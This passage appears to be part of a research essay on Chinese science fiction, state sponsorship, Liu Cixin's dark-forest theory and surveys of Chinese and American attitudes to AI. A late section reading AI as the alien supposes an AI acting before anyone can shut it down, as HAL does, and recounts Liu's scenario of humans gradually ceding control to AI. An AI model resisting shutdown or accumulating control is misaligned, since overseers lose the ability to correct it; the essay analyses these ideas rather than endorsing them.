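Sponsorship reaches authors as well as film studios and theme parks. The Beijing government's *Global Call for Entries for 4th Science Fiction Planet Competition* (2026) offers prizes totalling 6.65 million yuan and includes a literature section. The association whose 1983 meeting condemned "spiritual pollution" still exists under a slightly different name. Its head, Wang Chunfa, wrote in 2026 that science fiction was emerging as part of China's national systems for culture and innovation.

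Subsidies may not produce the films officials hope for. In *China's authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics*, Shen (2020) reported that some experts questioned whether state initiatives could lead to better science fiction. Subsidies could still affect which stories get filmed, since a producer choosing between two scripts has a financial reason to pick the one that fits the guidance.

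### Dancing robots and company futures

Hua Li thinks official displays of technology have a similar influence. At the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, the New Year variety show on state television, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a dance. Li told Domino Theory that such displays encourage writers to focus on positive stories about robots, in line with government policy. Nathaniel Isaacson regards the dance as a political performance meant to demonstrate the Party's competence.

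Li knows the field well, and the mechanism is believable because writers can see from such a show what the state is proud of. But she does not name an author who changed a story because of it. The Gala is also too recent to explain a pattern that commentators described years earlier.

Conn told Domino Theory that Chinese science fiction tends to be backed by technology companies that work with the government. She finds that it often deals with technologies that are nearly here, which makes the companies' products seem normal. Her example is *AI 2041* (2021), a book of ten stories by Chen Qiufan with commentary by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China. Lee has invested heavily in the kinds of technology the book describes.

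*The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, a hostile review by Hernandez, quotes Chen as saying that he and Lee wanted to portray a future in which AI could influence people and society positively. Chen told Yi-Ling Liu that he tended towards darker endings and Lee towards positive ones. The stories still have some dark elements. In one, people who have lost their work to automation receive fake jobs in a virtual world. In another, a currency based on how much compassion an algorithm detects in people's behaviour soon becomes corrupt. Hernandez remarks that other writers could have made dystopias out of the same material.

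*AI 2041* is good evidence that a sponsor can affect the tone of a story, since Chen has said that his co-author, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, preferred happy endings. It is weaker evidence about Chinese censorship, because the book came out first in English for an international market, and an American investor might well have wanted the same optimism.

Conn argues that critical fiction also makes new technology seem normal, because it treats the technology's arrival as inevitable. Hua Li described one possible example, a story by Tang Fei in which an AI runs a household and frees the wife from chores, but only the husband can change its settings. Tang criticizes the family more than the machine, and readers may conclude that every home will have such an AI. But if praise and criticism both make technology seem normal, it is hard to imagine a story that would count against Conn's view. A survey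 of readers before and after they read such stories would be a fairer test.

Company leaders sometimes describe science-fictional futures of their own. In April 2026 科普时报 printed a prediction by Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, that the world might soon have ten billion AI agents. Zhou described them as ten billion new species with their own society and an extraordinary collective intelligence. A Hollywood film about the end of humanity could start from the same premise, but Zhou expresses no alarm in the printed remarks.

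### Whether policy explains the missing revolts

These controls and incentives suggest a different explanation for any shortage of Chinese stories about machine revolts. Leaders who were already optimistic about technology may have approved and paid for gentle stories, and discouraged the rest. The usual argument is that gentle stories made the public, and then its leaders, optimistic about AI. If official optimism instead produced the stories, they could not also be independent evidence of where that optimism came from.

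The best support for this explanation comes from the Mao years, when editors had to apologize for publishing "Siema", the Soviet story about a murderous robot. The evidence since then is less direct. The newspapers of 1983 did not single out machine revolts, and the authorities have let Chinese audiences see Skynet on screen. Other causes, such as the genre's long confinement to children's publishing, could also have kept the number of robot-apocalypse stories down.

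Fiction from Taiwan and Hong Kong would help test whether Chinese tradition or mainland policy discourages stories about machine revolts. Writers there share much of the mainland's literary heritage but for decades worked under different political controls. If tradition is the cause, such stories should be scarce in all three places, but if policy is, they should be scarcer on the mainland. The comparison would be imperfect because, as Song and colleagues point out, writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong drew on British and American models while the mainland was still following Soviet ones.

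The *Wandering Earth* films are very hard to reconcile with any simple version of the policy explanation. Both passed official review and drew enormous audiences, although the computer MOSS abandons the Earth in the first and plans to destroy humanity in the second. Officials also endorsed the first film, which Zhang Wei held up as the model for the 2020 guidance because it put China at the centre of saving the planet and showed collective effort. The second film came out in 2023, after the guidance was in force.

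Censors evidently do not forbid machine revolts as such, and may care more about who wins and who gets the credit. ChinaFile's *Same Old China Story Keeps Chinese Sci-Fi Earthbound* connects the first film with Xi Jinping's 2013 instruction to propaganda workers to "tell China's story well". A hostile computer can fit into such a story if brave and well-organized people defeat it. Policy might therefore affect how machine rebellions end in Chinese films much more than whether they occur.

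Two very successful films cannot show how an unknown author would fare with a bleaker script, in which the computer belonged to a Chinese ministry and nobody stopped it. An editor might advise against that story as early as Chen's publishers did with his story about California.

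## The dark forest and extinction in Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy

Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy, the most famous Chinese story about human extinction, has no machine revolt. It consists of *The Three-Body Problem*, which a Chinese magazine began to serialize in 2006, *The Dark Forest* (2008) and *Death's End* (2010). By the end, aliens have killed almost everyone in the Solar System. Chinese readers of these books have encountered the idea of extinction in great detail, even if they have never read about a robot revolt.

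The story begins during the Cultural Revolution, when Red Guards beat to death the father of Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist. Years later, at a secret military base, she contacts Trisolaris, a planet about four light years away whose three suns keep ruining its civilizations. One of its inhabitants warns her not to reply. Ye has lost hope in humanity, so she replies anyway and invites the Trisolarans to come. They launch an invasion fleet that will take more than four centuries to arrive.

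The Trisolarans worry that humans will overtake them in the meantime. They send ahead "sophons", each a single proton unfolded, etched with computer circuits and folded up again. The sophons spy on Earth and spoil experiments in particle physics, which stops progress in basic science. Humans still build a large space fleet over the next two centuries and feel ready. A single Trisolaran probe, shaped like a drop of water, then destroys nearly the whole fleet.

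Luo Ji, a sociologist, finds a defence. He has worked out why the universe seems so quiet, and he has tested his theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which an unknown attacker then destroyed.

### The argument, premise by premise

Luo Ji's theory has four premises:

1. Survival is a civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
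3. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilization can make a sudden leap in ability and become dangerous. Liu calls this a technological explosion.

The premise about growth explains why civilizations would fight over matter. If a civilization's use of matter grew 1 percent a year, it would increase about 20,000-fold in a thousand years, so even a galaxy would eventually be too small.

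The chain of suspicion applies even if both sides are peaceful. Suppose one civilization learns that its neighbour means no harm. It still doesn't know whether the neighbour believes the same about it, and a frightened neighbour might attack. Learning that the neighbour is not frightened only moves the doubt back another step. People on Earth can usually settle such doubts by talking, and they share a biology and a history. Two civilizations fifty light years apart would wait a century for each reply.

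That delay is also why a technological explosion matters. Humans went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years. A civilization that looks harmless when it is first spotted could be far ahead of the observer by the time a message gets there and back, so leaving it alone isn't safe even if it is weak now.

Luo Ji concludes that a civilization should destroy any other it finds and keep its own position secret. He compares the universe to a dark forest in which every civilization is an armed hunter, moving quietly and shooting at anything alive. The theory is also a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems to have room for them.

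### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much each part of the argument contributes. Let *q* be the chance that a neighbour will one day destroy you, and *L* your loss if it does. Let *c* be the direct loss from striking first, and *r* the added chance that your strike exposes you to destruction by someone else. Assume the strike always works.

If you wait, your expected loss is *qL*. If you strike, you pay *c* and take on an expected loss of *rL*. Striking therefore pays when

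(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a neighbour has only a 1 percent chance of ever destroying you (*q* = 0.01), with *L* = 1,000,000 and *c* = 1. Waiting has an expected loss of 10,000. If *r* = 0.001, striking has an expected loss of 1,001, which is 8,999 less than waiting. If *r* = 0.02, the expected loss from striking rises to 20,001, so waiting is better.

This change comes from *r*, the risk created by others noticing the strike, rather than from the cost of the weapon or the horror of extinction. Making *L* a thousand times larger would raise the stakes on both sides, and striking would still be worthwhile only if *r* were below about 0.01. If nobody else could ever notice the strike (*r* = 0), it would be worthwhile to destroy a neighbour with little more than a one-in-a-million chance of ever harming you.

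Luo Ji's four premises are all reasons to think that *q* is above zero, but none of them shows that *r* is smaller than *q*. His conclusion also requires that a civilization can destroy a star without giving itself away. That assumption is especially awkward for this theory, because it describes a universe full of fearful civilizations that might notice the attack and strike the attacker.

### Objections and replies

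The argument holds up fairly well when there are only two civilizations. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews sixteen earlier treatments of the choice of whether to attack, including a 2018 article by Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis that applies a Cold War game to first contact. In such a game, both sides would do best if neither attacked. But holding back is disastrous if the other side strikes, so attacking is safer for players who cannot communicate. Game theorists call this a Hobbesian trap. Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy reported in 2024 that the trap gets worse when each side also reasons about the other's beliefs, which supports Liu's chain of suspicion.

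Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, objects that ten of the sixteen treatments assume everyone knows who the players are, although a civilization can never be certain that it has noticed everybody nearby. To see how much this matters, Dam takes a case that favours striking, in which a neighbour will keep attacking until someone stops it. The civilization wants to survive for as many time steps as it can. If nobody else acts, it can expect to last 2.63 of three steps by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing.

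Dam then adds the chance that an unseen party attacks, helps or strikes the neighbour itself. Striking remains the better choice under every possible belief about such parties only if that chance is at most 44.5 percent. The limit falls to 39.8 percent over six further steps and to 3.9 percent over two hundred. This steep fall depends on the generous assumption that an unseen party might protect the civilization almost perfectly. If nobody ever helps, the limit stays at about 47 percent over all three periods.

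Striking can also be safer than waiting. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it. A stronger enemy then has less reason to expect the striker to be alive and goes elsewhere. The striker can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing. In the terms of the worked example, *r* can even be negative. Dam argues that nobody can recommend striking or holding back by studying the neighbour alone.

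A defender of the dark forest can reply that hunters would try not to be seen. In *Death's End*, the alien who destroys the Solar System works from a ship far from its home world. This answers the objection only if witnesses could not trace the weapon. Liu can assume that in a novel.

The Cold War also supplies an argument against him. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, points out that two hostile powers could each destroy the other and had a rationale for a disarming first strike. Korhonen thinks even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred. According to Dam's review, Jebari changed position somewhat in a 2024 article with Andrea Asker, which argues that a crowded universe is grounds for hope. If one civilization lives nearby, there are probably many more, and something must be keeping them from attacking one another. Jebari and Asker leave open what that is,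 which makes their case hard to assess.

Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* analyses the trilogy's strategic problems formally. One of its models treats the strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains if someone takes on a burden, and each hopes someone else will. In a forest with many hunters, each might leave the shooting to the others.

Physics offers limited support for hiding. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a civilization that travels at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly for the travellers than for the rest of the galaxy, so from their point of view rivals could emerge very suddenly, which would give them a strong motive to stay undetectable. The paper distinguishes this strategy from the "Berserker" hypothesis, in which a civilization sends probes to destroy possible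 rivals before they become dangerous. Luo Ji recommends both hiding and killing, though an attack may reveal the attacker's location.

Liu does not defend the theory as science. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), he describes the darker themes as devices to hold readers' attention and wonders whether he would include them again. So many people have taken them for real laws of the universe that he feels "I have lit a fire that now burns beyond my control". In the fuller Chinese text of the interview, Chen Yuanyuan's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), he still favors caution. Asked about new international guidance against unauthorized replies to alien signals, he calls it common sense, like teaching children not to open the door to strangers, but he does not suggest attacking aliens.

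### Deterrence by exposure

Luo Ji uses the theory to deter the Trisolarans, arranging to broadcast the position of Trisolaris to the galaxy if its forces keep coming. Other civilizations would then destroy it, and they would soon find Earth as well, because the two worlds are close together and have exchanged messages. The Trisolarans give in. *Glimpsing truths in the three-body problem*, an Irish review in Position Papers, describes the result as mutually assured destruction and notes that it forces the Trisolarans to share their technology.

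The trilogy parallels nuclear strategy closely enough that *"The Three-Body Problem" and International Relations* (2026), an academic collection from the University of Florida Press, uses scenes from the books to explain deterrence, negotiation and game theory. Luo Ji's axioms also resemble neorealism, the international relations theory that states put survival first because no higher authority protects them.

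This kind of deterrence depends on one person, the Swordholder, who controls the switch that would expose the Trisolarans. Let *p* be the chance that the Swordholder would use it, *G* what the Trisolarans gain by conquering the Earth, and *D* what they lose if they are exposed. An attack is worthwhile for them when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pD*. They estimate *p* at about 90 percent for Luo Ji, so an attack is worthwhile only if *G* is more than nine times *D*. They estimate it at about 10 percent for his successor, so *G* only has to be more than a ninth of *D*.

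The Trisolarans attack within minutes of the handover, accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction. This fits oddly with the dark forest, where a civilization kills its neighbours over tiny risks to its own survival. The best defence of the plot is that the Trisolarans' three suns may destroy them anyway, so staying at home is dangerous too.

### Cheng Xin and Thomas Wade

The public chooses Cheng Xin, a gentle aerospace engineer, as the successor over several male candidates. Thomas Wade, a ruthless former intelligence chief, had also wanted the job, but the police arrested him for trying to murder her before she agreed to stand. When the attack comes, she cannot bring herself to doom two worlds, and she lets go of the switch. The Trisolarans occupy the Earth and drive its people into Australia. The crew of a distant warship eventually sends the broadcast, and unknown hunters destroy Trisolaris.

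Humanity now knows that it will be attacked too. Wade wants to build ships that travel at the speed of light, although the government has banned the research. Cheng Xin lends him her company on the condition that he stop if she tells him to. When his followers prepare to fight the government, she tells him to stop. Wade keeps his promise, and the government executes him. Decades later an alien weapon flattens the Solar System into two dimensions, and the only way to escape is on a ship of the kind he wanted to build.

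Cheng Xin twice chooses not to kill, and both choices lead to catastrophes that Wade might have prevented. *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (2023), an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, reports that critics in China find social Darwinist, misogynistic and totalitarian tendencies in the trilogy. The misogyny charge has plenty of support in the text. During the long peace, men have become so delicate that Cheng Xin at first mistakes them for women, and voters choose her because she seems motherly. Some Chinese readers call her *shengmu*, "holy mother", an online insult for people whose kindness seems harmful.

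On the other hand, a woman makes the most ruthless decision in the trilogy, to invite the invasion, and billions of people who wanted a comfortable guardian gave Cheng Xin her office. But Liu decided what would follow from each choice, and he could as easily have written a plot in which Wade's private army started a war that killed everyone. The novels show the harm mercy would do in a dark forest, but they are not evidence that it would do the same in the real universe.

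Chinese state institutions celebrate Liu's books, but some on the far left attack them. AsiaNews (2026), a Catholic news agency, reports that small neo-Maoist groups call his works "poisonous weeds" and portray him as an elitist who serves the ruling class.

### An alien threat and a machine revolt

The sophons, the trilogy's most important machines, are obedient servants on the scale of five plot types because they do what the Trisolarans built them to do. They are a disaster for humans because they obey somebody else. The scale does not cover this possibility, since it focuses on machines and their own makers. The trilogy therefore does not count as a Chinese story of machine revolt, unlike MOSS's plot in the *Wandering Earth* films.

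The trilogy's threat also differs from a machine revolt in its origin. Frankenstein and the factory owners in *R.U.R.* make the beings that destroy them, and their stories raise the question of what they should have done differently. The Trisolarans evolved on another planet. Ye Wenjie bears some blame for inviting them, but no character regrets the invention of the radio telescope, and the hunters who destroy the Solar System have never heard of her.

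The remedies are also opposite. Someone who takes *The Terminator* seriously might decide not to build Skynet, whereas in the trilogy safety comes from developing more technology sooner. The worst thing the Trisolarans do to humanity at first is to stop its progress in physics, and one of the worst things humans do to themselves is to ban research on faster ships.

Many Chinese readers would recognize that lesson from their history classes. In The Ideas Letter, Selina Xu quotes a saying that Chinese schoolchildren learn, "Backwardness brings on beatings by others", and connects it with the memory of foreign powers plundering China, which had been slow to industrialize. The saying also describes the Trisolaran invasion well, though Xu does not make that connection. A reader badly frightened by the trilogy could, without contradiction, want China to develop AI faster.

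In some American science fiction, too, the threat is not the fault of human inventors. The Berserker hypothesis takes its name from Fred Saberhagen's stories, which began in 1963, about ancient alien war machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. Humans need better weapons to fight them. The trilogy and *The Terminator* differ partly in their kind of plot, and American writers have used both kinds for decades.

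### Reading AI as the alien

An advanced AI could also have uncertain intentions and make sudden leaps in ability. The trilogy can therefore be read as a warning about machines, even though Liu wrote about aliens.

Liu himself has compared AI to aliens. In the interview that Chen Yuanyuan published in October 2026, he called AI a philosophical "other", as aliens are the other in the universe. He said that if AI passed the singularity, the point at which it rapidly outstrips human intelligence, while humans stayed as they are, AI would itself have become the alien, and humanity would first have to face the question of its own survival. The English edition of People's Daily left out this passage and several other answers. It probably just cut them for length, because the state-run Global Times had already printed the remark in English in Chen Xi's *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization*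 (2026).

纪源资本's *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), a post by a Chinese venture-capital firm, applies the dark-forest theory to AI. It suggests that several autonomous AI systems with different goals might guard against one another because none could know what the others intended. If people and AI were forced into opposition, they might likewise guard against each other and struggle over control. The firm concedes that an AI need not have a living creature's instinct to survive.

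Two scholarly works come close to the idea of AI as a hostile alien. Dam notes that the question of whether to strike first arises wherever agents can harm one another without knowing who else is present, and gives open networks of autonomous agents as an example. *From Computable Society to Predictive Mutual Alienation*, an essay on Chinese science fiction, traces the chain of suspicion to civilizations' inability to predict one another's behaviour, which leads them to resort to annihilation. But the essay is mostly about algorithms that predict people, such as recommendation systems, so it offers little support for the idea.

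The comparison works better for some parts of the theory than for others.

| Part of the theory | Civilizations in the trilogy | People and an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first | Liu assumes it | An AI might not care about surviving for its own sake, though most goals are easier to reach if nobody switches it off |
| Growth in a finite world | Rivals will eventually compete for matter | Rivals could compete for energy and computing power, which people now supply |
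| Chain of suspicion | Messages take years and the minds are alien | People can talk to an AI at once and study how it works, but may still misjudge its aims |
| Technological explosion | A weak civilization can overtake a strong one between two messages | An AI that helps design its successor could speed up its own progress |
| Strike first and stay hidden | Each side can attack from a distance and keep quiet | People can shut a system down but cannot hide from one they use every day |

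The biggest difference between AI and the Trisolarans is that people make AI. Developers can at least try to influence a system's goals, test it and delay its release, whereas Luo Ji has no say in what the Trisolarans want. Because people make AI, the question of fault, which the alien plot left out, also returns. If an AI became like the alien in Liu's remark, its makers would have created the threat themselves, as Frankenstein did, and building more AI faster would no longer be an obvious remedy.

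If "striking" means shutting down a useful AI system, people lose its benefits, so *c* is no longer trivial, and it rises as they come to depend on the system. An AI that cared about continuing to run would have its own reason to act before anyone could shut it down, as HAL does in *2001*.

### What Liu has said about AI

In an interview with the online channel 食贫道, which 纪源资本 described on 7 December 2026, Liu was affectionate about AI but uneasy about how fast it might improve. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of data, but Liu had expected a breakthrough to come first from other approaches, such as programming explicit logical rules or letting programs compete and evolve. He thought that if one of those approaches now succeeded and someone combined it with existing models, AI might improve far more than people expected. He also said to watch for AI that helps create the next generation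 of AI.

He doubted that people could judge a mind so far above their own, just as an ant on a table cannot tell how clever a human is. Yet he said he did not worry about AI replacing or controlling humanity. He thought AI might one day travel into the universe on humanity's behalf, because human bodies are too limited for the journey.

Liu's interview with Chen Yuanyuan appeared in People's Daily on 10 October 2026. He said that he "loved" AI and admitted that this was unusual. In the paper's English version, he says that AI points to the future of civilization on Earth and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful". He thought talk of a singularity might be too simple, because people still had many options and could take precautions. He said they might also merge with AI through brain implants, joining it if they couldn't beat it.

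At a public discussion on 28 March 2026 with the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan and two businessmen, he had been gloomier about humans merging with AI. He compared AI to an express train that does not stop at the station, saying it would pass humanity in an instant and then pull further ahead. He said that adding a small human part to something so much more intelligent might mean little, and that the idea of merging was perhaps a way for people to console themselves.

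At the same event he described how people could lose control to AI without any rebellion. They would hand over minor tasks first, then important decisions, until AI ran most of society. The AI might be willing to give the power back, but by then people might not want it or know how to use it. He called this a road of no return. It would be hard to place this scenario above "obedient servant" on the scale of five plot types, even though humans are no longer in charge at the end.

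When the chair asked Liu how he would write AI into the Three-Body story, he talked about *The Wandering Earth* instead. If he were writing it now, he said, people could also escape the dying Sun by uploading their minds to a computer small enough to carry away. He had imagined minds living on as software as early as 1989, in *China 2185*.

Liu's statements in 2026 make him an odd example of Chinese optimism about AI. He is enthusiastic about AI and thinks it may displace humanity, and he does not seem to find those views contradictory. A survey that asked only whether he felt positive about AI would miss the second view. The setting doesn't explain his bleaker remarks, because a state institute for science popularization organized the March discussion and the Party's main newspaper published the October interview.

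Nine years earlier, Liu had thought that machines with human-level intelligence were still very far off. He said so in an online conversation with the novelist Hao Jingfang on 17 November 2017, which Li Sikun (2017) reported for a Chinese newspaper in *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代*. Liu also said that the media had greatly exaggerated the near-term effects of AI, but that people might be underestimating the long-term ones. He expected machines eventually to reproduce almost everything that seemed uniquely human, including creativity, because the brain obeys the same natural laws as everything else. He was relaxed about unemployment, since no scientific law requires people to work in order to live.

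Li also quotes a passage from *The Dark Forest* set some two hundred years in the future, when people can synthesize food but artificial intelligence still cannot manage one person's finances. Within the story, the sophons' blockade of physics offers a reason for this. The passage also suggests that Liu, writing in about 2008, did not expect AI to achieve much for a very long time. That may be why the trilogy has no rebellious machines, since he would have had little reason to make such limited technology the villain, whether or not he trusted it.

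## What surveys and experiments show about stories and public attitudes

The best-known evidence that people in China are more hopeful about AI than Americans comes from a yearly international survey on AI that the polling company Ipsos has run since 2022. Respondents say whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

Commentators quote different Chinese results from this survey, partly because they use different years. Qualtrics, a survey software company, gives the 2024 figure, 83 percent. The share was 78 percent in 2022, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that it had risen 9 percentage points by 2025. The 2025 share was therefore about 87 percent, consistent with the "more than 85%" that Zilan Qian quotes in Asterisk. Ipsos gave Stanford the 2025 Chinese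 data separately and may not have published it in its own reports, which has probably added to the confusion.

In another survey, the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about the benefits and risks of AI. The Star's *The East-West AI divide*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the results for the two countries.

| Survey | Statement | China | United States |
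|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | Same | 83% | 39% |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Same | About 87% | Under 45% |
| KPMG, 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |

The KPMG figure for China is about 18 points below the Ipsos figure for the same year. The surveys differ in both sample and wording, and the word "risks" may lead people to think about what could go wrong. Anyone who quotes a single number for Chinese optimism should therefore say which question respondents were asked.

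Sampling is a bigger worry than wording. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, or about 770 per country. Chance would rarely move a result by more than 4 percentage points in a simple random sample of that size, but these surveys did not use simple random samples. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys such as KPMG's can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, who may be unusually keen on AI.

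This problem would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If the 87 percent described only the better-connected half of Chinese adults, only about 1 percent of the other half could agree with the statement for the national figure to match an American figure of 44 percent. The KPMG researchers found that differences between countries remained after they allowed for age and education. The gap is almost certainly real, though it may be smaller than in the headline figures.

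### Attitudes to extinction

A survey question about AI products and services reveals little about whether people fear a machine revolt. Someone who likes using a chatbot to plan dinner could still think AI will one day kill everyone.

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at China's two most prestigious universities, 518 at Peking and 510 at Tsinghua. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, 64 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

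The researchers had closely translated that question from a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 17 percent thought AI was very likely to cause human extinction and another 27 percent thought it somewhat likely. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because one was of students at elite universities and the other of the general public, and the answer options differed. Americans appeared more than twice as worried as the Chinese students. The research group Rethink Priorities got lower estimates in another American survey, when it asked about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years.

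The contrast looks smaller in other answers. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. On a question about everyday worry taken from the American survey, about 49 percent of the students placed themselves at the unworried end of the scale, compared with 72 percent of American adults. The scales may not match exactly, but the students do seem to have had some worries.

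The students were familiar with the idea of dangerous AI. Half thought that AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans. About 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed it. In American polls, between 51 and 61 percent supported a pause. When the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, surveillance came first with 27 percent and existential risk came second.

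The students volunteered through online forums open only to members of their universities, and received a small payment. They are not a representative sample of China's population, although some of them will probably go on to hold influential positions there. The survey had no questions about what they read or watched, so it cannot link their views to fiction.

### Seventy-one imagined futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese and German attitudes to AI in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 of these, chosen at random, on how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it would be overall.

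On a scale from −100 to +100, the 60 Chinese participants rated the overall value of the futures at about +20 on average, and the 52 Germans rated it at −12. The Chinese participants also saw less risk (4 versus 18) and more benefit (22 versus 7). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the futures were.

But whether these participants showed a cultural gap depended on how the researchers asked. When the same people filled in a standard questionnaire on general attitudes to AI, the two countries did not differ significantly. The Chinese scored 4.34 for positive attitudes and the Germans 4.32.

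The Chinese participants saw less risk in these futures than the Germans did, but they still took it into account. When Brauner and colleagues used the risk and benefit ratings to predict the overall value participants gave a future, the two counted about equally for the Chinese participants, while benefits counted roughly twice as much as risks for the Germans.

Neither group was preoccupied with a machine revolt. Hollywood films are well known in Germany, yet the German participants put AI destroying humanity and AI regarding humans as a threat among the least likely futures. The Chinese participants saw misuse of AI by criminals as the greatest risk.

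This study was small, and its participants were highly educated. The researchers recruited through friends and social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Each statement received only about a dozen ratings per country, so the results for individual futures are unreliable. For instance, the Chinese participants rated AI that supervises private life as less beneficial than AI that destroys humanity, which is more likely due to chance in so few ratings than to a considered preference.

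Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2022 comparison of the two countries by Sindermann and colleagues. It found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans, but it did not find the same difference in fear. If that is right, people can welcome AI more without being less afraid of it, so a poll about benefits is a poor guide to fear.

### The last bus

Qian goes further, arguing in Asterisk that some of the apparent enthusiasm is fear. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in China's state sector. Many also lost the housing, medical care and social life that their work units had provided. At the same time, people on the south-eastern coast were growing rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that missing this chance means missing everything.

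In Qian's account, the last bus was learning English around 2000, learning to code in the late 2010s, and then AI. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026 thousands of people, including retired people and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their devices, although the state had issued several warnings about its security.

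People who feel this way would probably agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. They might mean that it improves their lives, or only that nobody can safely ignore it. Qian cites a survey in which 95 percent of respondents were willing to accept AI, although 49 percent believed it would replace jobs.

Qian is right that the usual questions cannot separate these feelings, but other questions provide some evidence that the enthusiasm is not all fear. Ipsos also asks whether AI products make people excited or nervous. Stanford HAI reports that China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement in 2025, while fewer than half of people in each country were nervous. Fear of being left behind should have made more people nervous, though someone might feel relaxed about an app and still worry about a career.

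Pollsters could test Qian's argument directly by asking whether people would be relieved or disappointed if AI stopped improving. They could also compare the north-east, where the layoffs hit hardest, with the south-east. If memories of the layoffs matter, people in the north-east should show more anxiety behind their optimism. The regional comparison would be imperfect because Qian thinks the mentality has since spread across the country.

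### Other reasons for optimism

The simplest explanation is that people in China can see that AI is useful. The Star describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, robots in hotels and restaurants, and medical chatbots that spare patients a long wait in hospital. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. According to Qian, the KPMG survey found that 88 percent of Chinese respondents deliberately used AI at work, compared with 48 percent of Americans.

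AI use and optimism about AI go together in this survey. Regular use at work was above 80 percent in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and trust was high in all of them. But it is hard to tell whether people like AI because they use it or started using it because they already liked it.

A second explanation for China's optimism is decades of rapid growth. The grandmother of Afra Wang, a technology writer quoted in the article, walked five hours to buy a clock so that the children would not be late for school. Drones now make deliveries above the grandmother's flat. For someone like her, new technology has usually meant a better life. Rapid growth would also help explain attitudes outside China. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, which found that people were mostly excited about AI in India,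 Brazil and Nigeria and mostly worried in the United States, Canada and Australia. China was not in the study, but its optimism looks less unusual beside those results.

The state also promotes AI through its "AI+" plan, which aims for the technology to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable with AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. A 2019 Chinese study by Cui and Wu, also described by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who used more media saw greater benefits in AI, but media use was not linked to how much risk they saw. Brauner and colleagues suggest that favourable coverage in government-controlled media may explain this. The study measured media use in general, so it offers no evidence about novels or films in particular.

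Official promotion could also make people reluctant to criticize AI to a pollster. Nobody has measured how much this affects the answers. In the student survey, students named surveillance as their greatest concern even though it is a sensitive subject in China, which suggests that not everyone holds back.

Part of the gap between Chinese and American attitudes to AI has to be explained by something about the United States. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, about 59 percent of people across all countries thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Americans were well below that average, and the Chinese were well above it. Only 31 percent of Americans in the survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. People could have these worries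 about work and government without having seen films like *The Terminator*.

These explanations could all be partly true, and none depends on fiction. Selina Xu's contrast between Chinese and American stories could account for some of the difference they leave unexplained, but an unexplained difference is not evidence for any particular cause.

### Experiments with stories

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether robot films influence views on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, in an experiment published in 2018. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots", to see whether frightening language mattered. They also asked which of a list of popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons,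 so that they had the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards.

In their summary for Good Authority, Carpenter and Young report that neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Few people who explained their views in their own words mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

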